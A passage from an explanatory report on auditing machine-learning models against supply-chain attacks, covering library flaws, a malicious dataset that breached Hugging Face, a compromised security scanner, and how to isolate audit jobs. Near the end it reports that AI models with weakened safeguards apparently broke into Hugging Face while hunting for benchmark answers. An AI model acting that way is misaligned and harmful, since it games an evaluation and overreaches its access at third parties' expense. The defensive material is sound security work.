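The second route gave an attacker only about 0.3 seconds, so it would work on a small share of downloads of a popular model. The last route matters more for an audit because a careful team downloads a model once, scans it and loads its own copy, and the library made no check in that case. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an official notice about three of the flaws, confirms that the developers had put the check in the download step. An auditor should therefore not accept `trust_remote_code=False` as proof that no code from the model will run.

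Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 30 April 2026, before Zaban and Shani published the details in July. The official notices appeared in May, so an ordinary scanner for known software flaws could have warned the team from then on. The model audit leaves libraries to such scanners, but its record should include the date the team last ran one.

A flaw in the Transformers library would have been harder to catch. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reports that malicious content in a model's configuration file could take effect during a routine load. A search for Python files in the download could miss this. The team would have to compare the configuration with the original developer's version, as it does with a chat template, and block any setting that nobody can explain.

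Reading the code helps only if the library then runs the same version. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers sometimes fetched newer code after the user had approved an earlier version. It printed a warning but still ran the new code. Loading a complete local copy on a machine with no network connection prevents the library from fetching anything else.

### A dataset that ran code

In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's systems through a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the upload-processing software to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruders then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal server clusters over a weekend.

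The audit would have missed this attack because its hidden-code check examines only model files. Its data-quality check then opens the dataset, which could have started the attack on a system with the same weaknesses.

The audit therefore needs to check datasets before any program opens them. The traffic-sign team could accept photographs only in common image formats and labels only as a plain text table, and refuse any dataset that comes with its own loading script. Scanning only for code would not be enough, because Elastic, a security company, reports that one of the two routes used HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can refer to data stored elsewhere. The attackers used this to read files on the processing machine. Anyone who has to accept files in such formats should first convert them on an isolated machine. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) similarly argues that processing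 outside data requires the same controls as running outside code.

Checking file identity would have helped Hugging Face's users find out whether the intruders had altered any models. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. A team with pinned digests could check its own models for changes without relying on the company's investigation.

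### When the scanner is the way in

Trivy is a free tool that scans software for security problems, and developers often run it automatically in their build pipelines. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) records that on 19 March 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to code that steals credentials. A tag is a movable name for a version, so a pipeline set to use an old, trusted version could get the attacker's code instead.

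Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, contained the attack the same day. NHS Digital, a technology body for England's health service, advised organisations to treat any pipeline that had run the affected software as fully compromised and to reset all of its passwords and keys.

The attack on LiteLLM, the library whose build process produced a malicious release, followed five days later. LiteLLM's developers believe it began with Trivy, which they ran as a security check (*Security Update*, 2026). The malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. People who used LiteLLM's official packaged server were not affected, because its build pinned the versions of the libraries it used.

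None of the six checks examines the tools that perform them. The team should pin each tool by its digest or full commit identifier rather than by a tag, which an attacker can redirect. The pin must also cover anything the tool downloads when it starts.

Pinning doesn't help if the team pins a malicious version on the day it appears. Waiting a week before adopting new versions would have avoided the malicious releases of both Trivy and LiteLLM. But this rule would also delay urgent fixes, such as the one for forged Sigstore signatures, so someone needs the authority to approve exceptions.

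### Limiting what the audit job can reach

An audit job opens suspicious files with complicated software, so the team should assume that the job will eventually run an attacker's code. The AI agent that built the fake Llama model accidentally demonstrated the risk. When the agent tested the malware, the malware published the agent's own API key and database password, which were on the test machine.

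The safest arrangement splits the audit into separate jobs:

| Job | Can read | Can write | Network | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The model at a pinned revision | Temporary storage | Downloads only | None, or one read-only token |
| Inspect | The downloaded copy and the pinned tools | A results folder | None | None |
| Sign | The results and the file digests | The audit record | Signing service only | Signing key |

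The signing job should never open the model. It should also treat the inspection job's results as untrusted text, because malicious code running in that job could have written them.

Blocking unfamiliar websites would not be enough for the fetch job, because the fake Llama and Mistral models sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, a site the job has to reach. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from Hugging Face but blocking upload requests.

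The inspection job should run on a virtual machine that the team deletes afterwards. A container, a lighter form of isolation that shares the host computer's operating system, is less safe. Antipov reports that one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could escape from a container and take over the host.

Scanners such as DITTO send code to a language model, which is difficult when the network is cut off. The team can run an open model locally, which also avoids having requests blocked by a commercial model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from its intrusion, commercial models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A scan counts as unfinished if the model refuses to examine a file.

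Isolation also can't stop a compromised scanner from reporting that a bad file is clean. A second scanner from another developer would help, as would scanning the pipeline's harmless test file in every audit.

### Failures of execution and failures of scope

Some of these attacks would succeed only if a team skipped a check or ran it on too few files. These are failures of execution. Others succeed because no check looks in the right place, which is a failure of scope. The first three checks would have given these results:

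| Incident | File identity | Write access | Hidden code | Extra check needed | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Llama model | Sends it to a reviewer | Passes | Stops it | None | Execution |
| Fake Mistral model without weights | Sends it to a reviewer | Passes | Stops it if Python files are included | Size of the weights | Execution |
| October's fake Qwen2 models | Sends them to a reviewer | Passes | Stops them if Python files are included | Publisher's identity, size of the weights | Execution |
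| diffusers, planted Python file | Passes | Passes | Stops it if Python files are included | Scan of libraries for known flaws | Execution for the file, scope for the library |
| diffusers, change during download | Stops it if the revision is pinned | Passes | Could miss it | Scan of libraries for known flaws | Execution for the pin, scope for the library |
| Transformers configuration flaw | Passes | Passes | Could miss it | Comparison with the original configuration | Scope |
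| Hugging Face intrusion | Passes | Passes | Doesn't examine datasets | Inspection of datasets before opening them | Scope |
| Trivy | Doesn't cover audit tools | Covers the team's tokens but not the developer's | Doesn't cover audit tools | Pinned tools, a delay before updates | Scope |

The distinction shows what to change after an incident. A failure of execution calls for a stricter gate, such as one that blocks any release containing an unscanned file. Running the existing checks more strictly would not have helped with the malicious dataset or Trivy.

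The checks for data quality, backdoors and robustness would not have stopped any of these attacks. That is weak evidence against those checks, because lists of known incidents probably understate how common backdoors are. Hidden code is much easier to discover after the fact because it steals keys, uses processing power and contacts other computers. Backdoors leave far fewer signs, and some are provably undetectable.

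### Risks outside the audit's scope

Even a perfectly run audit would leave several risks untested. An outsider may be able to use a model's answers to work out whether a particular photograph was in its training data, or to recover some of that data. Testing for this requires running privacy attacks on the finished model. Someone can also copy a model by sending it many photographs and training another model on the answers. Each request may look like normal use, so the main defence is to limit and monitor requests.

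The serving software needs its own security review, because the same model file can be harmless on one server and dangerous on another. The chat template in the fake Llama model contained code that tried to escape the restrictions on templates. The Transformers library blocks this attempt, but a server that processes templates without those restrictions would run the code.

Tools that an AI agent can call add another risk, because they can turn a model's output into an action. Some of the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found were designed to exploit this. Agents also use skills (packages of instructions and code for particular tasks) that people share on sites such as ClawHub. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries across ClawHub and Hugging Face. A team can pin and scan a skill's files, but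 it also has to decide what the agent may do without a person's approval.

A model can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI attributed the July intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models, and Zaban and Shani note that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with the models' files, so digests and malware scans would have given no warning.

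Judging what aims a model has learned requires evidence about its training, its behaviour and the monitoring around it. In an October 2026 review, the nonprofit evaluator METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, but mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.
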